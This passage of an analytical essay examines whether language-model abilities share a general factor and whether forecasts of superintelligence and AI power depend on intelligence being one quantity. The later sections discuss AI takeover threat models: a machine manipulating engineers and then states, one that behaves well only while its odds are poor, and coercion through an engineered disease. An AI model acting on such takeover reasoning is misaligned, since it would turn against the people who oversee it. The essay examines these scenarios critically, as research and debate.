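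Finally, the models are not independent cases. Nearly all of them use the same basic design and learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and many are closely related. OpenAI and Cohere supplied 17 of the 29 models in the 2023 study, and the leaderboard's thousands of models had only 64 distinct architectures. Related models tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so a sample of 4,395 models contains much less information than a sample of 4,395 people.

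### What rose and fell

The "rise and fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the first component's share of the variance when the models from each period are analysed separately. On four benchmarks, the figures are:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
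| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

With a fifth benchmark added, the share falls from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, each with seven models. The models' scores rose throughout, so the fall means that their abilities became less closely related. Krakauer thinks companies all began by training larger models on more data, and later started to specialise in things such as long chains of reasoning or writing code.

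There are too few models to support much of this account. The rise starts from three models, and the lowest point is based on four, which Krakauer says is too few for a statistical test. Only 42% of the full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks is filled in, and some of the correlations could be based on as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks will have a correlation stronger than .88, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Krakauer compared the results with randomly shuffled scores and found that the first component was larger than chance would produce in every case tested, but no second component was.

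Range restriction may also explain part of the fall between the middle periods. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores have less room to differ, and the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%. By the formula for job applicants, halving the spread of scores on one of two benchmarks lowers a correlation of .90 to about .72. Krakauer's average correlation on four benchmarks fell from .90 to .73. The spread may not have shrunk by half, but a smaller reduction would still explain part of the fall without any specialisation.

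Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from subtracting the general component from the scores, which produces negative correlations whether or not any abilities compete. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −.24, and Krakauer takes this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, and if they all vary equally, their average correlation has to be about −1/4. For example, school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlate at −.80 after this subtraction, but at +.47 when Krakauer removes only the effect of date.

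### One number for every model

If a general factor accounts for most of the differences among models, it makes sense to give each model a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses S-shaped curves like Kearns's, but with each model's unknown capability in place of its size. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that make the curves best match the known scores. The index can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, which is useful because developers stop reporting scores on old benchmarks once they become too easy.

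Such an index assumes that a model with higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark where capability helps. Suppose two models have capabilities of 1 and 2, and two equally steep benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 3. The models' expected scores are 73% and 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% and 27% on the hard one. Because the index gives each model only one number, it can't represent two models that are each better at something, and it has to treat any change in their ranking between benchmarks as error.

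Such changes should be common, even with a strong general factor. After removing the effect of date, the average correlation between Krakauer's benchmarks is .71. At that correlation, if two models have the same date, the one that scores higher on one benchmark will score lower on the other about 25% of the time. For school arithmetic and graduate-level science, which correlate at .47, the figure is about 34%. These estimates use the earlier formula for comparing two people's ability and success, and assume that scores follow bell curves.

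Haznitrama and colleagues gave well-known models of 2025 the same 200 text versions of Raven's matrices twice, first with eight answers to choose from and then without any.

| Model | Choosing an answer | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 scored lowest of the three models in one format and highest in the other. With 200 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so some of the gaps could be due to chance. But between the two formats GPT-5 gained 20 points on Grok and 24 on Claude, which chance would not easily explain. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers had switched off extended reasoning for Grok and Claude after it made them do worse.

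Rankings also change between kinds of test. Dhar and colleagues point out that models which score higher on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't always do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. *Triangulating LLM Progress* (2025) studied open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Models that scored higher on logical and causal reasoning tended to do better both on large question-and-answer benchmarks and in interactive games, whereas scores on working memory and emotional intelligence were significantly related only to results in games.

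A single index is therefore a good guide to progress over several years, when nearly every ability improves, but a poor guide to which of two current models will do a particular job better.

### Abilities that rise together can still be uneven

Correlations among models also don't show whether the models are above or below human level on each test. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on text puzzles and 10%, 15% and 20% on picture puzzles. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but if people score 50% on both tests, all three models are above human level with text and below it with pictures. The correlation doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on how each model compares with the average model on each test. AI systems can therefore show a strong general factor and still have very jagged profiles, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that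 seem no harder.

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such a profile by giving ten models versions of three tests designed for people. On Raven's matrices, people got 81% of the picture puzzles right but about 44% of the text ones, while the models did better with text. In another test, the player had to find tokens hidden in boxes without searching the same box needlessly. GPT-5 scored .63 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and .99 when it also got a description in words that added no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged .41 on an easy picture version, and its results varied widely over three identical runs. People scored about .96.

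The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hard for models and for people. Eight of the ten models showed either no resemblance to the human pattern or a tendency towards the opposite one. The two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, correlated with the human pattern at .72 and .79, about as closely as people matched one another. This evidence is early, since the human group had at most 11 people on the new tests, but it suggests that as models improve, what they find hard may become more like what people find hard.

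The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to stay unlike us. They object to what they call the linear model, which places all minds on one scale running from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. Their definition of intelligence resembles Legg and Hutter's, but they think there is no principled way to weight the many possible goals and environments. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, but another, just as reasonable, would give it a very different score.

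Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI is designed differently and did not evolve in the natural world. Their main example is image-recognition software. Someone can alter a picture in a way that no person would notice and make the software mislabel it. Against critics who take such errors as proof that the software understands nothing, they cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the software was responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. People have blind spots too, and nobody thinks that optical illusions prove we lack general intelligence.

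One bizarre failure doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence. A high score on an IQ test isn't enough to show that it has broad abilities, because the correlation between IQ scores and other abilities was found in people and has to be established separately for machines.

Their case against a single scale depends more on the data than they acknowledge. They cite Gardner for the claim that human skills correlate poorly, which is wrong for language, mathematics and spatial reasoning. When abilities correlate, the choice of weights in an index matters much less. Suppose five benchmarks all correlate at .71. One index counts them equally, and another counts the first benchmark five times as much as each of the others. Across models, the two indexes correlate at .97. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the indexes would correlate at only .75. So almost any reasonable index gives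 similar results when comparing language models on tests that correlate this strongly.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a stronger case when the comparison is between machines and people, or when it includes skills, such as grasping objects, that the usual benchmarks leave out. If a model beats people on text puzzles but loses to them on picture puzzles, whether it is above or below human level depends on how much each kind of puzzle counts, and correlations among models' scores can't settle that.

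They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and machine designs differ. That doesn't follow from the difference alone. A different design is a reason to expect different mistakes, but machines could still make fewer mistakes than people on every task.

### What could be holding the abilities together

Unlike the general factor in people, the one in language models has a fairly clear common cause, since more computing power and data tend to improve most abilities. But computing power and data are external to the systems, and they could work by improving either one general ability or, as in Thomson's model, thousands of small ones that different tests share.

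Some changes in training seem to move abilities in opposite directions. Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training in following instructions scored higher on the reasoning factor (*r* = .44) but lower on language modelling (*r* = −.50). A change that acted only on a single general ability would move both scores in the same direction, so this training probably affects something narrower. But there were only 29 models, and they differed in other ways too.

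Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can copy their subject, give one copy extra training in mathematics, and measure how much better it becomes at law, planning or picture puzzles. If it improved on every test in proportion to how strongly each test loads on the general factor, that would be evidence of one shared ability inside the model. The correlations support a weaker claim, that a language model that is better than other models of its date at one kind of benchmark problem is usually better at the others too.

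## Whether forecasts of superintelligence need intelligence to be one quantity

Even if the abilities of language models rise and fall together, it may make no sense to call a machine smarter than a human. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, but is less intelligent than we are in other ways.

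Kelly also predicts that AI systems will surpass people in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better", because engineers can't optimise everything at once. Two hundred years of industry have produced machines that run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than any human, but no single machine that beats an average person at everything they do.

Kelly's prediction that no machine will do everything better than people undermines his first claim. The prediction requires comparing machines with people one ability at a time, and a machine that was better in every ability would be smarter than people in a clear sense. The phrase therefore has a meaning, though it is still unclear whether any machine will fit it, and whether forecasts of superintelligence need one that does.

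### A pool of services, and a quantity unlike mass

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technology, objects to treating AI as one thing with a level of intelligence. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, on his site AI Prospects, he separates the ability to learn from the ability to do. We call children intelligent for learning quickly and adults intelligent for skilled work, and an adult with a certain kind of amnesia can have great expertise but learn nothing new. AI developers typically train a model, then put it to work. They can also run millions of copies of it, let one model delegate to another, and combine vision models with language models. Drexler describes all this as "a pool of resources, not a thing". He had set out this view at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he called it "comprehensive AI services".

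Drexler expects the pool to grow stronger. He writes of AI at a superintelligent level, and thinks people could manage it because it need not be a being with a will. His objection applies to forecasts about a single machine's goals, and has little bearing on forecasts about how much machines will be able to do.

The computer scientist Julian Togelius questions whether intelligence is the kind of quantity that forecasters have in mind. In *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity* (2023), he notes that mass has a simple definition, can take any positive value and means the same thing for any object. Nobody has found a definition of intelligence like that which also matches how people use the word. Intelligence might be more like computing speed, where the same number of instructions per second means different things on different machines, or like colour, where each component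 has a maximum. It might also be like funniness, in that most people agree some jokes are funnier than others, but if the best joke a person has ever heard is a 10, it is hard to imagine one that scores 100.

Togelius admits to being confused, and concludes only that an unbounded scale of intelligence, independent of any organism or machine, is very questionable. That is a good objection to a phrase like "a thousand times smarter than Einstein", which requires a unit of intelligence. But "smarter than Einstein" requires only an order, and we can put things in order without a unit, as when we judge one joke funnier than another.

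### Clear comparisons at large gaps

Scott Alexander argues that intelligence can be as loose a concept as bodily strength and still be useful. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he says that calling the boxer Mike Tyson stronger than Alexander's grandmother stands for many smaller claims, for example that Tyson could lift heavier weights, has a firmer grip and would win at wrestling. These claims are so closely related that they are probably all true or all false, so one word can cover them. It is less clear whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win a boxing match and the other lift more. Insisting on an objective answer would take the concept too far. But the word "strength" would be worthless if arm strength, grip and fighting ability were unrelated.

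By this standard, intelligence does about as well as strength. Alexander gives a correlation of .72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, and .76 between the grip strength of people's two hands. With a correlation of that size, a lead in one skill reliably predicts a lead in the other only when the lead is large. Assuming bell curves, a student who is a quarter of a standard deviation ahead of another in mathematics has only about a 57% chance of also being ahead in verbal skill. The chance is 77% for a lead of one standard deviation and almost 99% for a lead of three.

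One reply to Alexander is that these correlations come from people, whose brains nearly all have the same parts. Testers can assume that people have sight, language and long-term memory, and measure how well they work. AI systems can lack any of them. A language model might do very well in a written exam on football but be unable to kick a ball, and there is no good answer to whether it is smarter than a self-driving car.

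That reply is right about systems of very different kinds. It is less convincing within one kind, since the scores of language models released around the same time are strongly correlated. Even so, the correlation supports only limited conclusions, because high scores on the abilities these models share are no evidence about an ability they lack.

### Better at everything, or at nearly everything

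Some comparisons don't depend on correlations. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a response to Kelly on Princeton's CITP Blog, uses the example of playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the blogger at all four skills, a relation decision theorists call dominance, and is therefore vastly better at the position.

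Suppose we could score three abilities on a common scale:

| | Mathematics | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System A | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| System B | 95 | 90 | 30 |

To get an overall score, we multiply each ability by a positive weight and add the results, with weights that sum to 1. System A's lead over the person is then

40 × (weight of mathematics) + 30 × (weight of planning) + 10 × (weight of persuasion)

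Every term is positive, so A comes out ahead whatever the weights. People who disagree about the weights will disagree only about the size of the lead, which could be anything between 10 and 40 points. A also comes out ahead if we multiply the three scores, as Togelius's further analogy with volume suggests, instead of adding them, or if we judge everyone by their weakest ability.

For System B, the last term is −20 × (weight of persuasion). With equal weights, B is about 22 points ahead of the person. If mathematics and planning count equally, the person overtakes B only when persuasion has more than 68% of the weight. A weight that high could be about right for the job of winning elections. If a job goes only as well as the weakest of the three abilities allows, B scores 30, which is below the person's score. Which of the two systems is smarter also depends on the weights: B is ahead of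 A if persuasion counts for less than 20%.

A reader of CITP Blog objected that we more or less know the component skills of a centre fielder, but may not know those of intelligence as well. This limits the argument, because if somebody discovers a fourth ability on which System A scores below 50, A no longer dominates. We could therefore know that a machine has won every comparison so far, but we could never be certain that it is better at everything.

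Correlations between abilities affect how often one mind is better than another at everything. If ten abilities were unrelated, one of two people picked at random would beat the other at all ten in only about one comparison in 500. If every pair of abilities correlated at .5, this would happen 18% of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares think one mind can be smarter than another without being better at everything. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer no. Another companion page, *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, compares two siblings. If one is better at composing music and the other at writing novels, neither is obviously smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, it seems silly to insist that they are equally smart.

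Counting skills gives each one equal weight, which is itself a choice. If all the differences in skill were the same size, the single skill would need more weight than the other two thousand combined to offset them. That much weight would be absurd for composing music, but less so for keeping a long project on course, since many of the other skills might be of little use without it. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this when they say that what matters is whether AI surpasses people at skills of immense practical importance.

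Their best evidence is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Alexander grants that humans aren't smarter than chimps in every way, but the abilities in which chimps beat us have done them little good. So even if Kelly is right that no machine will do everything better than people, people could still end up in the chimpanzees' position. But the example doesn't show which abilities made the difference, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular machine has enough of them.

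Kelly's rule about trade-offs doesn't exclude a machine that beats humans at every task, either. A decathlete gives up some speed for strength, and specialists beat him in all ten events, but he still beats an average person in every one. A trade-off limits what a system can do with fixed resources, and a machine doesn't have to run on the 20 watts or so that a brain uses.

A group of machines can also dominate even when no machine in it does so alone. Suppose three programs each beat the person in the table at a different ability and lose at the other two. If each job goes to the right program, the group wins at all three. Drexler's pool of services thus makes dominance easier to reach, at least for work that separate programs can divide between them. Kelly's industrial example has the same weakness. No machine beats a farm worker at everything, but a tractor, a baler and a milking machine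 can together do much of what he did.

### What each forecast assumes

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic forecast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition requires the machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, but it doesn't require intelligence to be measurable on a single scale. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

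That last step uses only a small part of the definition. A machine that surpassed people at designing AI but was hopeless at music and small talk could still start the process. Alexander compares it to steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can become stronger still, and this is clear without a theory of strength. Drexler accepts a similar loop but doesn't put a single machine at its centre, because he sees AI research as a collection of tasks that AI increasingly performs. Even Kelly, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version of his essay on his own site, The Technium, lists among possible minds one that can create a greater mind, which can create a yet greater one.

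If the machines improve only at designing machines, however, they may become excellent designers and little else. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers addresses this by restating the argument in terms of two capacities, without the word "intelligence". The first, G, amplifies itself, because systems with more of it can create systems with more still. Programming ability might be an example. The second, H, is something we care about, such as the ability to do science. In his version, a large enough rise in G always brings a rise in H.

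G(*x*) is the amount of the first capacity that a system *x* has, and G′(*x*) is the most that any system created by *x* could have. Chalmers assumes that people can create a system with more G than their own, and that from then on, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. If the first system has δ times our G, each later generation can have at least δ times the G of the one before. With δ = 1.1, 49 generations are enough to reach 100 times our G. If the second capacity, H, rises more slowly, so that 100 times as much H requires 1,000 times as much G, then 73 generations are enough to reach 100 times our H.

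This argument requires more than a ranking of systems by intelligence, so Togelius's objection has some force here. "Ten per cent more" has a meaning only on a suitable scale, and Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one. Machines that score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on one scale would score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a logarithmic scale, so the same machines would no longer show a doubling. Kelly's complaint that nobody has shown intelligence to be growing exponentially has the same problem, because whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. A capacity with a natural unit, such as the time a system takes to finish a given piece of research, would avoid much of this problem.

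Growth could also run out. If one generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He suggests in reply that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet it seems to be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and others have not supported their assumptions about growth. His objection would be just as serious if intelligence were a single quantity.

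Kelly also asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at the maximum. Chalmers had considered this possibility, and thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit. The argument only requires the scale to extend some way beyond us, though Kelly supposes it requires an infinite one.

### What a jagged profile rules out

Uneven abilities most weaken the forecast that AI will reach human level on some date and then surpass it. A system may surpass people at mathematics years before it surpasses them at handling objects, in which case there is no such date. According to the CITP Blog, machines will surpass us gradually, in more and more dimensions. Chalmers's original definition of superintelligence is also hard to apply. It requires a machine to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and nobody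 can compare those distances without choosing how much weight to give each ability. The forecast that machines will be better than people at everything has a clear meaning, but a single lasting weakness would make it false.

Good's argument that a machine could design a better one still holds if the machine's weaknesses lie outside AI design. If, however, it writes excellent code but chooses experiments badly, people have to choose the experiments, and progress is limited by how fast they can do so.

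Chalmers treats it as a substantive open question whether other abilities would improve along with design ability. He suggests that scientific ability is more likely to do so than happiness is. But he gives two reasons why uneven abilities matter less. First, the abilities need to go together only within some type of system that the machines can build, so it doesn't matter that a language model and a self-driving car have little in common. Second, a designer doesn't need to have an ability to build a system that has it. Programmers who could not beat the world chess champion wrote a program that did, and a machine with no skill at persuasion might likewise build a persuasive one.

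Forecasts in which one machine outmanoeuvres humanity have the strongest requirements, because a single system must have a whole set of abilities and its own goals. A jagged profile of abilities makes such a system less likely, and so does Drexler's argument about pools. He grants that powerful agents are possible but thinks they have surprisingly little value, because other ways of organising AI are equally capable. AI companies have since put great effort into building agents, so they evidently disagree. The forecast that AI will take over a large part of paid work requires much less, because employers can replace people one task at a time with whichever system does each task best.

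### Realists, pluralists and what they fear

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace much of the disagreement about AI to two conceptions of intelligence. Realists, as they define them, believe that one universal process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking distance and direction, which works well in featureless terrain but would be disastrous in a forest, where other animals steer by landmarks. Realists would call these two solutions to the same problem of planning a path. Pluralists reply that only a human observer sees a single problem, and that there is no common scale on which to rank the solutions.

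According to Oldenburg and colleagues, the two camps also fear different things. Realists see superintelligence as the main danger. They look for a single way to make AI systems do what people intend, and tend to favour regulating AI by its general capability. Pluralists give more weight to harms in particular fields, such as biased software in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and want separate rules for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of pluralist regulation because it sorts systems by the context in which people use them, but the Act also places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models.

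They are wrong that the camps draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues took the range of GPT-4's abilities as a sign of early general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell quoted an engineer's remark that such claims are like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon, but her paper came out in 2021, two years before GPT-4.

The connection between what people think intelligence is and what they fear is weaker than Oldenburg and colleagues suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the single scale and are among those most afraid of superintelligence. Someone else could believe in one universal process and think machines are nowhere near it. Oldenburg and colleagues do allow for mixed positions, and note that many researchers may worry about both kinds of risk.

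A strict pluralist can resist the dominance argument by denying that people and machines ever perform the same task. On this view, a program that gets sums right may not be doing anything comparable to human arithmetic. That could be true of what happens inside the program, but most forecasts of superintelligence are about results. A company can lose a contract to a rival's AI system, for example, regardless of how the system worked out the bid. Chalmers stipulates that he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour.

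Strict pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word explains nothing. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful to study, including how dangerous a system is to other agents. A pluralist could study that danger one skill at a time, for example by testing whether a system can break into computers or persuade people to hand over their savings, without deciding whether it is smarter than humans.

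## Whether more intelligence would bring much more power

A machine could surpass people at every mental skill and still gain little power if power depends mostly on authority and trust, as Patel thinks it does. He writes on his Dwarkesh Podcast site that games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea of power, because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning and little else. Outside games, soldiers and tax officials carry out a president's orders because they accept his authority, and they would ignore a cleverer stranger who gave the same orders.

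Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't intelligence overrated?* that political skill is the work of brains too. Patel largely accepts this, since he grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. But he doubts that AI companies are building such a mind. They train models to do valuable jobs such as coding, and he sees little connection between being good at those jobs and gaining power. Intelligence tests hardly predict people's success in negotiation, which gives him some support. But this doesn't show that political skill would be harder to train than coding if a company chose to train it.

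One of Patel's readers asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, power requires some intelligence, even though the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that powerful people can use far more intelligence than their own by hiring physicists. This shows how much they value intelligence, but also that the physicists work under their orders. An AI system with only technical ability might likewise make whoever controls it more powerful without having any power itself.

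### Problems that are too easy or too hard

The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023), argues that returns to intelligence diminish quickly on most problems, though he calls himself a novice on AI and says his confidence is low. In his view, extra ability is wasted on very easy problems, such as 5 × 5, and barely helps with very hard ones. He says a person with an IQ of 120 will give a more sensible answer than a person with an IQ of 80 about how the United States could bring democracy to China, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. He also argues that no amount of intelligence, at least on the scales we know, would persuade Xi Jinping to resign in the hope of playing American football for Kansas City. Hanania thinks people overrate intelligence because they care so much about the narrow range of things that some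 humans can do and others can't, such as getting a degree.

This argument is flawed because a problem no human can solve may still be solvable. A chimpanzee who judged problems by what chimpanzees can solve would call nearly everything humans have built impossible. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. Even if most problems are too easy or too hard for more intelligence to help, solving a few in between could be enough to bring great power. One of Hanania's readers suggests that a machine could bypass politics and coerce people with an engineered disease, but that assumes engineering the disease is not itself too hard.

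Hanania also asks how a machine would learn to take over the world. Chess programs became superhuman by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, which works because the simulated game is identical to the real one. A machine would have to check a simulation of society against real society, and it could do that properly only if it already had the control it was trying to gain. Society is also complicated. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six people and about 54 quadrillion for a country of 330 million.

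Nobody who has seized power had a model of all those pairs. Life insurers predict fairly well how many customers will die in a year without knowing which ones, and politicians get by with rough ideas about large groups. Hanania considers a machine that makes no grand plan and outwits whoever stands in its way at each step. He replies that the steps get harder, that a machine able to manipulate a few engineers may not be able to manipulate a state, and that people would have time to respond, perhaps with other AI systems. He thinks a sensible machine would then see that its chances were poor and keep doing its job. These are good reasons to think that a takeover would be difficult. But on this argument the machine behaves well because its chances are poor, and greater ability could improve them.

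The AI researcher François Chollet makes a more general argument for diminishing returns, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion (2026). Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into results, and argues that this efficiency has a limit, so a mind near it can hardly improve, just as a nearly perfect ball can hardly get rounder. He grants that machines will think faster and remember more, but thinks people can get much of that benefit from computers and other tools.

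Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch, perhaps because nobody can be much better than that at choosing lunch.

Any well-defined task must have a best possible performance. How close people come to it varies by task, and chess is one of the few where anyone can measure the gap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough for the best humans to avoid losing. Computers can now give away about 2.4 pawns, and it isn't clear that they have stopped improving. The best human players were therefore far from perfect, even though chess had been a serious profession for more than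 a century.

### What better measurement buys in a chaotic system

Some problems resist intelligence for a reason that has nothing to do with human limits. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, then

error after *t* days = error today × 2^*t*

Suppose that today's temperature readings are off by 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every day, and a forecast becomes useless when it is off by 5 degrees. The error can grow 50-fold, so the forecast stays useful for log₂ 50, or about 5.6 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add log₂ 1,000, or about ten days. A millionfold improvement would add only about 20 days, because each extra day requires twice the accuracy.

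Better reasoning may add even less than better instruments. The error doubles because of how the atmosphere works, so even a perfect reasoner with today's readings could make useful forecasts only 5.6 days ahead. Real weather forecasts become random after about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

Human affairs don't seem to behave like this at the timescales researchers have tested. The same article describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting events, could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If errors doubled every day, gaining 240 days would require an absurdly large improvement in accuracy. So either errors in politics grow much more slowly, or ordinary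 forecasters failed to use most of the information they had. The study doesn't show how much information the superforecasters left unused.

Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits control. A person can balance a broomstick on one hand by correcting small errors before they grow, although nobody could predict where it would fall a minute later. In the weather example, the error would never more than double if someone could measure and remove it every evening. Chaos is therefore a serious problem for a machine with a fixed ten-year plan, but less so for one that has the means to act, watch what happens and adjust.

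### Waiting for experiments and for people

Smith describes an AI model disproving an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture in a year when most people's lives changed little. He quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who says a smarter reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new facts, because those come from contact with reality.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations adopt them. Electric dynamos were common for nearly 40 years before they showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to reorganise their buildings, production lines and training. In August 2024, 40% of American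 adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes are harmful. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them crash millions of times to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a hospital program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which could not help a doctor who hadn't yet noticed the problem. Much of the most valuable knowledge, such as whether a drug or an economic policy works, requires experiments on people, and societies won't let AI companies run those as fast as they like.

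Even instant thought would make a project like the chemist's, with ten months of waiting out of twelve, only 1.2 times as fast.

But intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds has a desired effect. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. If a mixture shows the effect whenever it contains the right compound, a chemist can test half of them together, discard the half without it, and repeat, finding the compound in ten tests. Few real problems are this simple, but how long someone waits for experimental results depends partly on how well they choose the experiments.

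Smith himself expects large gains even if AI never becomes much cleverer than a person. Some of these gains could come from knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says no one at Zeiss could explain how, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. An AI system connected to sensors throughout a factory might work out such tricks quickly. He also suspects that parts of nature follow "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp but not for a machine. Nobody knows how many subjects follow such laws, but language may be one, since researchers looked for its rules for decades with little success before AI models learned to use it fluently.

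The limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe also don't apply equally to everyone. A hospital has to wait for a regulator's approval, but a criminal doesn't, and neither does a campaign that uses AI to write to voters. Their evidence is therefore stronger for slow economic change than for the view that nobody will gain much power from AI in the meantime. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not the technology. That is a fair point about what AI could eventually do, but slow institutions would still give people more time to prepare.

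### Humans and mice

The correlations between test scores and success are modest, but they come from people whose brains are all very much alike. A correlation between how fast mice learn a maze and how much food they find, whether .1 or .5, would not show that an animal with a much more capable brain could build a city. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans with mice to show what correlations among humans leave out. A commenter in *Against intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, similarly says that anyone who denies that intelligence is very useful needs another explanation for our species' success.

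Humans also differ from mice in having hands, language and long childhoods, and in passing on what they learn, and these differences may explain some or all of humans' greater power. One of Patel's readers points out that a single human on the savannah isn't very powerful, but a large enough group is. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that human power comes from technology rather than from intelligence, and *AI Is Not Normal Technology* asks where the technology came from if not from intelligence. It came from the intelligence of a great many people over thousands of years, so a lone mind with human ability and no access to their work would accomplish very little. AI models don't start from nothing, because they learn from much of what those people wrote.

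The comparison between mice and humans shows that a large difference in intelligence can be part of an enormous difference in power. It can't show what a further increase above the human level would do, because the gains in power might level off just above that level or continue.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the fair comparison is between an AI system and a person who uses AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in the person too, so by definition machines could never pull ahead. For some years after computers surpassed the best chess players, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone. According to the essay, the human stopped adding anything around 2013. Experiments could test whether people remain useful partners in other work, and the answer may differ between jobs.

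### Copies and collectives

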